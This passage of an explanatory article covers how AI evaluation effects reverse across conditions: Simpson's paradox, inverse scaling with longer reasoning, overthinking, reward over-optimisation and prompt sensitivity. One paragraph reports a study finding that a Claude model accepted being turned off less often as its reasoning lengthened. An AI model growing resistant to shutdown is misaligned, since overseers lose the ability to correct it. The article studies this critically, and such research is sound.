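# Evaluating AI systems whose effects reverse direction across conditions

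## What does it mean for an effect to reverse direction?

Most evaluations of AI systems compare an outcome with and without some change, such as giving a model a new prompt, more time to reason or another round of training, or giving people access to the model. An effect reverses direction when the same change raises the outcome under some conditions and lowers it under others. For example, a prompt may improve a model's mathematics but hurt its reading comprehension. A little extra reasoning may improve a model's answers, but a lot more may make them worse. Researchers in medicine, epidemiology and toxicology encountered such reversals long before AI researchers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

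### Effects and averages

An *effect* is the expected outcome with a given change minus the expected outcome in the *reference condition*, which is the baseline without the change. For a group g (a kind of question, a type of user, a model or a setting),

$$\text{effect}(g) = E[Y \mid \text{change}, g] - E[Y \mid \text{reference}, g]$$

where Y is the outcome, for instance the share of questions a model answers correctly, and E is its average over many repetitions. The effect across a whole population is then a weighted sum of the group effects, with each group's share of the population, w, as its weight:

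$$\text{average effect} = \sum_g w_g \times \text{effect}(g)$$

The sign of an average effect depends on how groups are weighted only if the effect is positive in some groups and negative in others. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) describe an imaginary population of ten women and ten men in which a heart transplant raises the women's risk of death from 40% to 60% and lowers the men's from 60% to 40%. The average effect is zero. If the population had more women than men, the transplant would do harm on average, even though its effect on each sex would be the same. They conclude that a treatment's average effect is always specific to a population with a particular mix of people. Similarly, a benchmark score is specific to the mix of questions its creators happened to choose.

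The same cancellation occurs among individual test items. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a new prompt turns 30 answers from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong. The score rises by 2 points although 58 answers have changed between right and wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, supplies the usual names for these changes. A *positive flip* is an item that goes from wrong to right, and a *negative flip* is one that goes from right to wrong. The paper's negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of items, which is 28% here. The change in score is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so it doesn't determine either rate on its own. If the old score was 50, a rise of 2 points is consistent with any even number of flips from 2 to 98.

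Negative flips have a cost that the average does not register. As *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out, an update with better average performance can still disrupt the software that processes the model's outputs, because items that used to come out right no longer do. Some flips are chance, since a model that samples its answers will flip a few items when nothing has changed. But large differences under similar scores also turn up without any sampling. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, with fixed prompts and deterministic decoding. Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of the questions, and the best models on 16% to 38%. (These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they are somewhat larger than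 flip rates would be.)

Flips scattered at random over a test would give an evaluator little to act on. It is another matter if they cluster. Say that half of the 100 questions are mathematics and half are reading comprehension:

| | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 27 | 4 | +46 points |
| Reading | 50 | 3 | 24 | −42 points |
| All | 100 | 30 | 28 | +2 points |

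With these group effects, the prompt lowers the score on any test with less than about 48% mathematics. A company whose users ask mathematics questions 30% of the time would lower its score by about 16 points if it adopted the prompt, even though the prompt scored higher on the benchmark.

### Differences in size and differences in sign

A *heterogeneous effect* is one whose size or sign differs between inputs, models, users or settings. Often only the size differs, so everyone gains or everyone loses. A *crossover interaction* is a heterogeneous effect that is positive in one group and negative in another, like the effect of the prompt in the table. Statisticians also call this a "qualitative" interaction or, as in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017), a "disordinal" one. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, a paper on clinical trials, uses "qualitative"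 more broadly, to include a treatment that helps one subgroup and does nothing for another. The strict sense, which requires opposite signs, is more useful for evaluation because a useless change and a harmful one call for different responses.

Whether two effects differ in size depends on the scale of measurement. In lung cancer data from *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), exposure to asbestos raised the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.50% among smokers. The effect is larger in non-smokers as a ratio (about 6.1 against 4.7), but more than six times larger in smokers as a difference. The difference is the relevant measure for a health authority deciding whose homes to clear of asbestos first. A crossover does not depend on this choice of scale, because a change that raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in another does so in both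 percentage points and ratios.

The sign of an effect matters mainly because it changes which action is right. When an intervention helps everyone, differences in the size of its effect matter only if there isn't enough for everyone. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug that would cure three extra people in one group or six in another. The second group should get the doses, but if there were enough for everyone, both groups should be treated. Under a crossover, treating everyone is the wrong policy however large the supply. They also give a real example, a trial of two breast cancer therapies, one with the drug tamoxifen and one without. Among patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, more were free of disease after three years on the therapy without tamoxifen, while every other group did better with it. It therefore makes sense to choose the therapy by age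 and receptor level. Similarly, for the prompt in the table, it makes sense to use the new wording for mathematics and keep the old one for reading, if a system can distinguish the two.

*Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) compares group effects with a threshold that the analyst picks, which need not be zero. Setting it at zero tests whether the change helps some people and harms others. A higher threshold suits a change that requires money or time, because a small gain in some group may not be worth it.

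A group label that separates the gains from the losses may not explain them. Hernán and Robins imagine a transplant that does more harm in Romans than in Greeks, and suggest that surgeons in Greece might be better. Nationality would then be a marker for quality of surgery, and better surgery in Rome would remove the difference. The label "mathematics" might likewise be a marker for short questions, or for questions with a numerical answer. A routing rule built on the label would then fail on a test where the mathematics questions lack that feature.

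### Dose and time

Many manipulations of AI systems can be applied in different amounts, or *doses*. A dose may be the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates on its way to an answer) or the strength of a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour). A *non-monotonic response* is an outcome that rises over one range of doses and falls over another. The European Food Safety Authority's *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses* builds on a definition from toxicology, in which the slope of the curve changes sign within the range of doses examined. The range matters because an experiment that stops before the turning point will show a curve that only rises.

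A change in the sign of the slope is weaker than a change in the sign of the effect. Take a model with these invented scores:

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% | 66% | 55% |
| Effect against 0 tokens | reference | +12 | +6 | −5 |
| Effect against 1,000 tokens | −12 | reference | −6 | −17 |

The slope turns negative after 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 the model still does better than with no reasoning. Reasoning becomes worse than none somewhere between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, a paper about substances that stimulate at low doses and inhibit at high ones, calls the dose at which the curve crosses the reference level the "zero equivalent point". An operator choosing a reasoning budget needs to know where the curve peaks, while one who can only turn reasoning on at a fixed budget or leave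 it off needs to know which side of the crossing that budget is on.

A crossover interaction compares groups at one dose, while a non-monotonic response compares doses within one group. Averaging over groups can make the first look like the second. Suppose that a low dose of steering raises scores by 10 points on half the inputs and lowers them by 2 on the rest, and that a high dose raises them by 12 and lowers them by 10. The average effect goes from +4 to +1, so the pooled curve rises and then falls, even though more steering steadily helps one half and hurts the other. No single dose is best for both halves.

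Effects can also reverse over time. One reason is that the mix of users changes. If a tool helps novices and slows down experts, its average effect will fall as novices become experts, and may become negative. Another is that the intervention changes but keeps the same name. Hernán and Robins describe two surgical trials with identical populations and protocols but very different death rates, because the protocol did not specify which surgeon should operate on which patient. "Access to an AI assistant" is similarly underspecified, since the provider may replace the underlying model between studies. A prompt that compensated for a weakness in the old model may be useless or harmful in the new one.

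The outcome may also differ at a later date. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which university students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used ChatGPT as a study aid scored 57.5%, against 68.5% for the others. Lobentanzer takes this as a sign that people may complete tasks quickly but learn less that lasts. This would be a reversal over time if the ChatGPT users had done better at first, but establishing that requires testing the same students at both dates.

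### Apparent reversals

Two comparisons can point in opposite directions without any effect having changed sign. The best-known case is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pooled comparison disagrees with the comparisons inside every group because the two conditions contain the groups in unequal proportions. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) gives medical data on the successes of two treatments for one illness:

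| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment 2 | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment 1 had a higher success rate than Treatment 2 in each study but a lower one in the pooled total. Three quarters of its patients were in Study 2, where success was rarer, while more than three quarters of the patients on Treatment 2 were in Study 1. If both treatments had the same mix of patients as the 700 overall, the success rates would be about 83% for Treatment 1 and 78% for Treatment 2. The average effect uses the same weights for both treatments, so it can't be negative when the effect is positive in both studies. The pooled totals use different weights for each treatment, which is why they can reverse the order.

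*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) examines about 33,600 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI coding agents. Project maintainers merged 53.8% of those with a human co-author label and 79.8% of those by an agent alone. Most of the agent-alone requests came from OpenAI's Codex, which submitted 64.9% of all requests, had a merge rate of 82.6% and used the label on only 1.2% of its work. The pooled gap is therefore weak evidence that human co-authors do damage. Comparisons within each agent reverse the pooled result almost completely, though Codex keeps a gap of 4.4 points in the original direction. These comparisons are still observational, because nobody assigned co-authors at random, and they don't correct for other imbalances, such as the type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found acceptance rates from 55.4% for performance improvements to 84.0% for routine chores,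 so an agent that receives more chores will look better for that reason alone.

People sometimes use the name "Simpson's paradox" for a different problem. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased on one attribute made it more biased on others. It found no such harm in the pooled results, but the analysis by context showed significant degradation in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper presents this as Simpson's paradox. If the model answers the same questions before and after training, however, the mix of questions is the same in both conditions, and the average conceals an ordinary heterogeneous effect. When the mix differs, the evaluator needs to reweight the results to a common mix to get an accurate average. With a heterogeneous effect, the average is already accurate, but the evaluator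 also has to report the results for each group.

*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) separates the surprise of observing a reversal from the harder problem of deciding how to act on it. The within-group comparison is usually the right one for choosing between two treatments or two prompts, provided the groups existed before the change. If the change moves cases between groups, the within-group comparison is misleading too. This happens, for example, when a new prompt makes a model decline hard questions and the groups are "answered" and "declined".

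The other apparent reversal comes from a change of reference condition. In the table of reasoning budgets, 4,000 tokens have an effect of +6 compared with no reasoning and −6 compared with 1,000 tokens. Both figures are correct, and two laboratories could publish them about the same model on the same questions. Similarly, students may do better with an AI tutor than with no help, but worse than with a human teacher. VanderWeele and Knol recommend using one reference for all groups or, better still, reporting the raw outcomes, from which readers can compute any comparison they need. If their lung cancer data were reported with separate references for smokers and non-smokers, readers would see only the ratios 4.7 and 6.1, and could not tell that smokers who were not exposed to asbestos had a higher risk than non-smokers who were.

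Changing the grader can also reverse an effect, even when the reference stays the same. Yang and Wang reanalysed a study of Russian state television, which had used human coders and found that officials were more likely to appear in good economic news than in bad, with an estimated difference of about 0.24. They had eight language models label the same news fragments. Some models' labels reproduced the finding, but two models' labels gave an estimate with the opposite sign. The sign therefore depended on which fragments each model labelled as mentioning an official.

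## Does more reasoning, training or scale always raise performance?

AI developers have improved their models mostly by increasing the number of parameters, the amount of training and, more recently, *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses to answer a question. Increasing each one usually improves performance but has also lowered it on some tasks or over some range. The experiments that found these declines vary in how well they isolate the cause.

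### Longer reasoning on misleading tasks

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. All nine came out in the first half of 2025 and have newer successors, so their scores are best treated as historical.

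In the simplest tasks, a model has to count two things, so the answer is always 2. For example, you might have an apple and an orange, and the question is how many fruits you have. Between the description and the question are one to five distractors, which are either statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. There were 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

As its reasoning got longer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with Python distractors. On questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the mathematical version and improved on the Python version with a larger reasoning budget. Its accuracy on the Python version still stayed below Opus 4's, even after Opus 4's decline. Longer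 reasoning on the same Python questions therefore helped o3 and hurt Opus 4, which is a crossover interaction between models.

In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. Gema and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to how a question looked, so they wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

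Another task was to predict the grades of 500 students from their habits. Of these habits, hours of study had the highest correlation with the true grades, at 0.73. With longer reasoning, Opus 4's predictions depended less on hours of study and more on factors such as sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Errors also grew for Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, but shrank for Qwen3-32B. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, the length of the reasoning no longer affected the errors of any model except o3-mini.

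Longer reasoning did not lower performance on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant information in its questions. Gema and colleagues reasonably take this as a limitation of the benchmarks, but it also limits what their own tasks can establish. They designed the tasks to produce declines, and if a model already answers a question correctly without reasoning, its performance on that question can only get worse. Their results show that longer reasoning can lower performance, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

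The same caution applies to Gema and colleagues' most striking safety result. They asked the models 15 sets of questions about matters such as power-seeking and self-preservation. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. They focused on the set about being turned off because its trends were clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. With so many combinations of models and question sets, a few clear trends could turn up by chance.

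### Requested length and natural length

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they told the Claude and open-weight models in the prompt how many tokens to use, chose a low, medium or high setting for OpenAI's models, and compared average accuracy across the requested budgets. Second, they sampled five responses to each question without mentioning length in the prompt, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared average accuracy across the ranks.

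The two methods often give conflicting results. The clearest case is a set of 200 "zebra puzzles", in which the model has to use a list of clues to work out who has which job, house and so on.

| Task | Models | Larger requested budget | Longer natural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, o3-mini | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| Zebra puzzles | o3, o4-mini, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Accuracy falls |
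| Counting, mathematical distractors | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Accuracy rises, then levels off | Accuracy falls |
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

(The paper is inconsistent about two of the zebra results with requested budgets. Its main text describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek R1, where the appendix reports a flat or noisy trend, and it describes Opus 4's accuracy as rising, dipping and recovering.)

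Gema and colleagues conclude that models left to choose how long to reason are more prone to overthinking. In the shortest responses to the zebra puzzles, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed their deductions. But *inverse scaling in test time compute 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that confusion may cause both the length and the errors. Ranking responses to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but an attempt that takes a wrong turn early will still tend to be both long and wrong, even if the extra tokens do no harm.

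This objection mostly doesn't apply to requested budgets, because the experimenter sets them before the attempt begins. However, requesting a budget changes the prompt as well as the length. The prompts told models that they must use all of their tokens and included keywords such as "ultrathink", and the actual length followed the requested length only loosely. The experiment therefore measures the effect of asking for more reasoning, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing a budget. The natural comparison instead shows which of several finished responses to trust, which for zebra puzzles is the shortest.

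The evidence that longer reasoning itself harms performance is therefore strongest for the Claude models on the counting task with mathematical distractors, where performance declined with both methods. Their performance also declined in a third version of the experiment, in which the prompt gave the models a budget but told them they did not have to use all of it.

### How accuracy can rise and then fall

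Many researchers report an inverted U, in which accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. A simple balance equation describes when the fall begins. Let $a_t$ be the share of questions that a model would answer correctly if it stopped after t steps. In the next step, it corrects a fraction $c_t$ of its wrong answers and loses a fraction $l_t$ of its right ones, so

$$a_{t+1} - a_t = c_t(1 - a_t) - l_t a_t$$

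The first term is the rate of positive flips and the second is the rate of negative flips. Accuracy falls when the model loses more right answers than it gains by correcting wrong ones, which happens when $a_t$ is greater than $c_t/(c_t + l_t)$. This is more likely at high accuracy, because the model has few wrong answers left to correct and many right ones to lose. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and each step corrects 10% of its wrong answers and loses 1% of its right ones. It gains 0.5 percentage points and loses 0.95, so its accuracy falls by 0.45 points. At an accuracy of 50%, the same rates would raise accuracy by 4.5 points.

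Constant rates don't produce an inverted U, however. If each step corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, accuracy levels off at 75% wherever it starts. For accuracy to rise and then fall on the same set of similar questions, the correction rate has to fall or the rate of new errors has to rise as the reasoning goes on. The correction rate may fall because the model fixes its easy mistakes first.

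Losses might become more common because models lose track of their earlier results. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose that a model's attention to those results becomes diluted, so the chance of an error grows with each step. They contrast this with an earlier explanation of the inverted U, in which errors accumulate at a rate that depends on how hard each sub-task is. Their evidence comes from puzzles that require exact tracking of a state. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% on puzzles that need 10 moves to 34% on puzzles that need 30. But longer puzzles are also harder, so this doesn't test how extra reasoning affects accuracy on the same puzzle.

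*Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) found that prolonging a model's reasoning with prompts such as "Wait" first raised its accuracy and then lowered it. The paper attributed this to growing variance in the model's outputs. Some added variance can help the model reach the correct answer more often, but too much can make it reach that answer less often.

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, derive an inverted U mathematically in a much simpler system. Their model estimates the weights of a linear regression from examples, and each reasoning step applies the same learned correction to the current estimate. If w is the true set of weights and $\hat{w}_t$ is the estimate after t steps, then

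$$w - \hat{w}_t = (I - M)^t w$$

where I is the identity matrix and M is a matrix that depends on the training and on the examples. The correction shrinks the error in some directions, but it may overshoot in others, so that the error there grows with every step. Say that the error halves at each step in 99 directions out of 100, and grows by 20% in the last one. If the average squared error starts at 1, it falls to about 0.045 after three steps and then climbs back to 0.38 after ten. Takanami and Pehlevan show that such growth occurs when the model saw too few different tasks in training, while sufficiently varied training leads to steady improvement or a plateau. They found the same qualitative behaviour in small attention models that they trained. It is a proof that a fixed procedure can overthink, though language models reason in a far less uniform way.

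An inverted U can also come from averaging over different kinds of question, as with the steering doses described earlier. In this invented example, easy questions only get worse with more reasoning and hard questions only improve:

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (half of the test) | 98% | 97% | 93% | 80% |
| Hard questions (half of the test) | 20% | 45% | 58% | 62% |
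| All questions | 59% | 71% | 75.5% | 71% |

The average rises and then falls because most of the gains on hard questions come before most of the losses on easy ones. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would recommend 4,000 tokens for every question. A system that could tell easy questions from hard ones would do better, averaging 80%, by using no reasoning on the easy ones and 16,000 tokens on the hard ones.

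### Token budgets and stopping points

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report an inverted U on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. They controlled the length of reasoning by *budget forcing*: if the model tried to finish early, they appended the word "Wait", and when it reached the budget, they ended its reasoning and made it answer. These are their results for a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family:

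| Token budget | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Flip ratio | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.84 |

The flip ratio is the number of negative flips divided by the number of positive flips, so accuracy must fall over any interval in which the ratio is above 1. Yet the ratio is 1.18 at 10,000 tokens, where accuracy is still higher than at 8,000. Each ratio may count the flips after the budget rather than before it. A caption in the paper defines the flips this way for a different test, a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, counting all those between a given budget and 16,000 tokens. That definition doesn't fit the science questions, because a ratio of 0.93 at 8,000 tokens would mean that accuracy is higher at 16,000 than at 8,000, when it is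 actually lower. Counting only the flips in the next 500 tokens would fit most of the table, but it couldn't produce a ratio for 16,000, the largest budget in the experiment.

Other figures in the paper are harder to explain. From 1,000 tokens onwards, it lists 142 positive and 31 negative flips for the mathematics problems, which would be a net gain of 111 right answers on only 60 problems. Zhou and colleagues also say that they sampled without randomness. Each accuracy should then correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 198, but 48.2%, 54.8%, 54.9% and 53.1% do not. Even if the reported accuracies are correct, the decline from 55.6% to 53.1% is only about five questions. The table is therefore weak evidence for an inverted U, though it illustrates the pattern reasonably well.

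Zhou and colleagues also let the model choose its own response length, to check that budget forcing hadn't caused the decline. Accuracy was 71.9% on responses under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% on those over 12,000. But they note that the long responses came mostly from harder questions, so the comparison would show a similar gap even if extra reasoning did no harm. Their analysis by difficulty is more useful for choosing a budget. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

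A cleaner approach is to cut one finished piece of reasoning off at different points. The short and long versions then come from the same attempt, so confused attempts can't be over-represented among the long ones. Guan, Li and colleagues did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), using six open-weight models on tests of mathematics, science and programming. They sampled 16 pieces of reasoning per question, cut each one roughly every 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from every cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the point with the highest measured accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points lower than at that point.

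Both of these figures overstate the problem, because Guan and colleagues picked the best point after seeing the results. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at every one of 30 cuts, with 16 answers per cut, luck alone would give the best cut a measured accuracy of around 75%, and the model would seem to lose 25 points by the end. The bias is smaller when a model is sure of its answer, because nearly all 16 answers then agree. This may partly explain why the measured loss was only 1.83 points on MATH500, a relatively easy set of mathematics problems, but 16.98 points on GPQA. Guan and colleagues also measured changes from one cut to the next, which don't depend on choosing a best point. Later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. Among the late changes that did occur, losses became more common relative to gains, and in some intervals outnumbered them. The balance equation predicts that accuracy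 will fall in exactly those intervals.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate wasted reasoning from damaging reasoning. They call it *verbose overthinking* when a model reaches the right answer, carries on and still ends with the right answer, and *harmful overthinking* when it ends with a wrong one. They tested models that reason about images, and compared no reasoning, full reasoning and stopping at the first point where the model would have answered correctly. A model called R1-VL had these accuracies on two of the benchmarks:

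| Benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.1% |
| MathVerse (mathematics with figures) | 26.2% | 52.8% | 68.5% |

On both benchmarks, full reasoning is better than none but worse than stopping at the right moment. Nobody could stop there in practice, because finding that moment requires the answer key. A model that wavers between the options of a multiple-choice question will also pass through the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck explained harmful overthinking, it would be most common in multiple-choice questions, but they found it in 11% of those and 24% of free-form questions. This is evidence against luck, although the free-form questions may also differ in other ways, such as being harder. They also found that existing methods for shortening reasoning cut verbose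 overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking, so a developer who shortens a model's reasoning to save money shouldn't assume that it will also make fewer mistakes.

### Recalling facts

Reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, such as a date of birth, though it can help the model derive a mathematical result. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models factual questions without access to outside sources. For most of the models, accuracy changed little with longer reasoning. The share of wrong answers often did change, because the models declined to answer more or less often.

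On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It lowered the share by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Most of these changes came from the models attempting more or fewer questions. Of the new wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% were to questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning. In 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

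Some of the written reasoning shows how this happens. In one case, gpt-oss-20b began with a tentative date, invented details to support it, and became confident in a wrong answer. Accuracy alone would have shown almost no effect of reasoning length on most of these models. Whether the effect is harmful depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Larger models

Inverse scaling originally meant that larger language models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In 2022, researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered cash for examples of such tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. In some of them, a larger model does worse because it has memorised more. For instance, if the prompt asks it to finish a well-known proverb with an unusual word, it may write the usual ending.

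Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with up to about five times as much computation as the largest in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four tasks. On six, it fell up to a certain model size and then rose again. Wei and colleagues suggest that these six tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do the easier one, and only the largest can do the one in the prompt instead. A researcher who had tested only small and medium-sized models would have wrongly predicted that performance on these six tasks would keep falling.

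Gema and colleagues later tested reasoning models on tasks from the contest and found that longer reasoning did little harm to performance. The tasks on which larger models do worse are therefore not, in general, the same as those on which models do worse when they reason for longer, so evaluators need to check for both kinds of decline.

### Earlier and later in training

A model can also get worse at a task partway through training while its general performance improves. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers released copies from many points in training. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They compared the model's preference for the two names, so guessing would be right half the time.

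The 160-million-parameter model started near 50%, fell to 31.7% after 2,000 training steps, and then rose to almost 100%. Over the same period, its error in predicting ordinary text fell steadily. All nine further training runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined also dipped below 50%, with an average low of 27.7%, so the dip isn't specific to one run. A model that had learned nothing about the task would score about 50%, so a score this far below chance means that the model systematically favored the wrong name.

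Dahiya and Blondin trace this preference to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Early in training, some of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, copy the repeated name towards the output. A head that suppresses the repeated name develops later. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature suppressing head into the early model, it produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement reached by the end of training, depending on model size.

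They also found an intervention whose effect reverses. They replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with the state from a similar sentence, then measured how strongly the model preferred the right name. They did this by subtracting the wrong name's score (*logit*) from the right name's, so the result is positive when the model prefers the right name.

| Stage of training | Before the intervention | After the intervention | Effect |
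|---|---|---|---|
| The dip | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

The same intervention helps the model during the dip and hurts it at the end of training. Replacing the state with random numbers had almost the same results, so the effects come from losing the original state rather than from what replaced it. The middle columns of the table help explain the reversal. Both interventions leave the model with almost no preference between the names, which is an improvement if it used to prefer the wrong name and a setback if it used to prefer the right one. Training mainly changed the reference condition. A researcher who tested the intervention only on the finished model would conclude that the state at the second "John" helps the model, which was not true during the dip.

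### Optimising a proxy

Developers often can't measure what they want directly, so they train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people will prefer, then select or train for outputs that it scores highly. The score is only a proxy for quality. Beyond some point, further optimisation leads to *reward over-optimisation*, in which it favours outputs that the reward model scores too highly, and true quality falls while the score continues to rise.

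Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at the necessary scale would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "true" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. One of the methods they studied is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They found that the true reward, relative to its starting level, follows the curve

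$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from that of the original model. The constant α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's mistakes take over. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far away.

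For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 outputs. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, which would require about 24 million outputs. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs therefore gives a slightly worse result than stopping at the peak, but a much better one than a single output. With this method, over-optimisation would usually start to lower the true reward well before it pushed the reward below its starting level.

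The proxy score keeps rising before and after the peak, so to find the peak, a developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings of the outputs chosen at several values of n.

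## Why does one prompt or steering change help on some inputs and hurt on others?

Developers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it by rewording its prompt or adding a steering vector to its activations. Both methods apply the same change to every input, but the effect can depend on the input, the model and the language.

### Polite and commanding prompts

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested whether politeness improves a model's answers. They gave the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond to two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Because answers vary between attempts, they ran every question 100 times with each of two openings, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

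GPT-4o's accuracy was about 60 percentage points higher with polite wording than with a command on one question, and about 60 points lower on another. Chance can't explain differences this large. If wording had no effect on any of the 198 questions, the largest difference would be around 20 points, because 100 runs give only a rough estimate of accuracy. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction, which range from 22 to 63 points, but they don't correct for the number of questions they tested. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 198, 17 of these 20 differences remain significant, so they are probably real if the runs were independent of one another.

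The gains and losses almost cancel. If the 20 listed differences all had the same sign, they would change the average accuracy over 198 questions by 3.6 points, but their net contribution is 0.4 points. Across the whole test, Meincke and colleagues found no significant difference between the two wordings for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, they found a significant difference in one of three comparisons, where the polite wording raised by about 7 points the share of questions that the model answered correctly in most runs.

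The experiment used only one polite and one commanding sentence, so it can't separate the effect of politeness from the effect of the particular words. Two polite sentences might differ just as much in their effects. Meincke and colleagues also did not find any feature of the questions that predicts which wording works better, so a developer could not use these results to choose a wording for a new question.

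They also tested an instruction to give the answer in a fixed format. Its effect depended on how often a model had to be right for a question to count as passed:

| Correct runs required | Effect on GPT-4o's pass rate | Effect on GPT-4o mini's pass rate |
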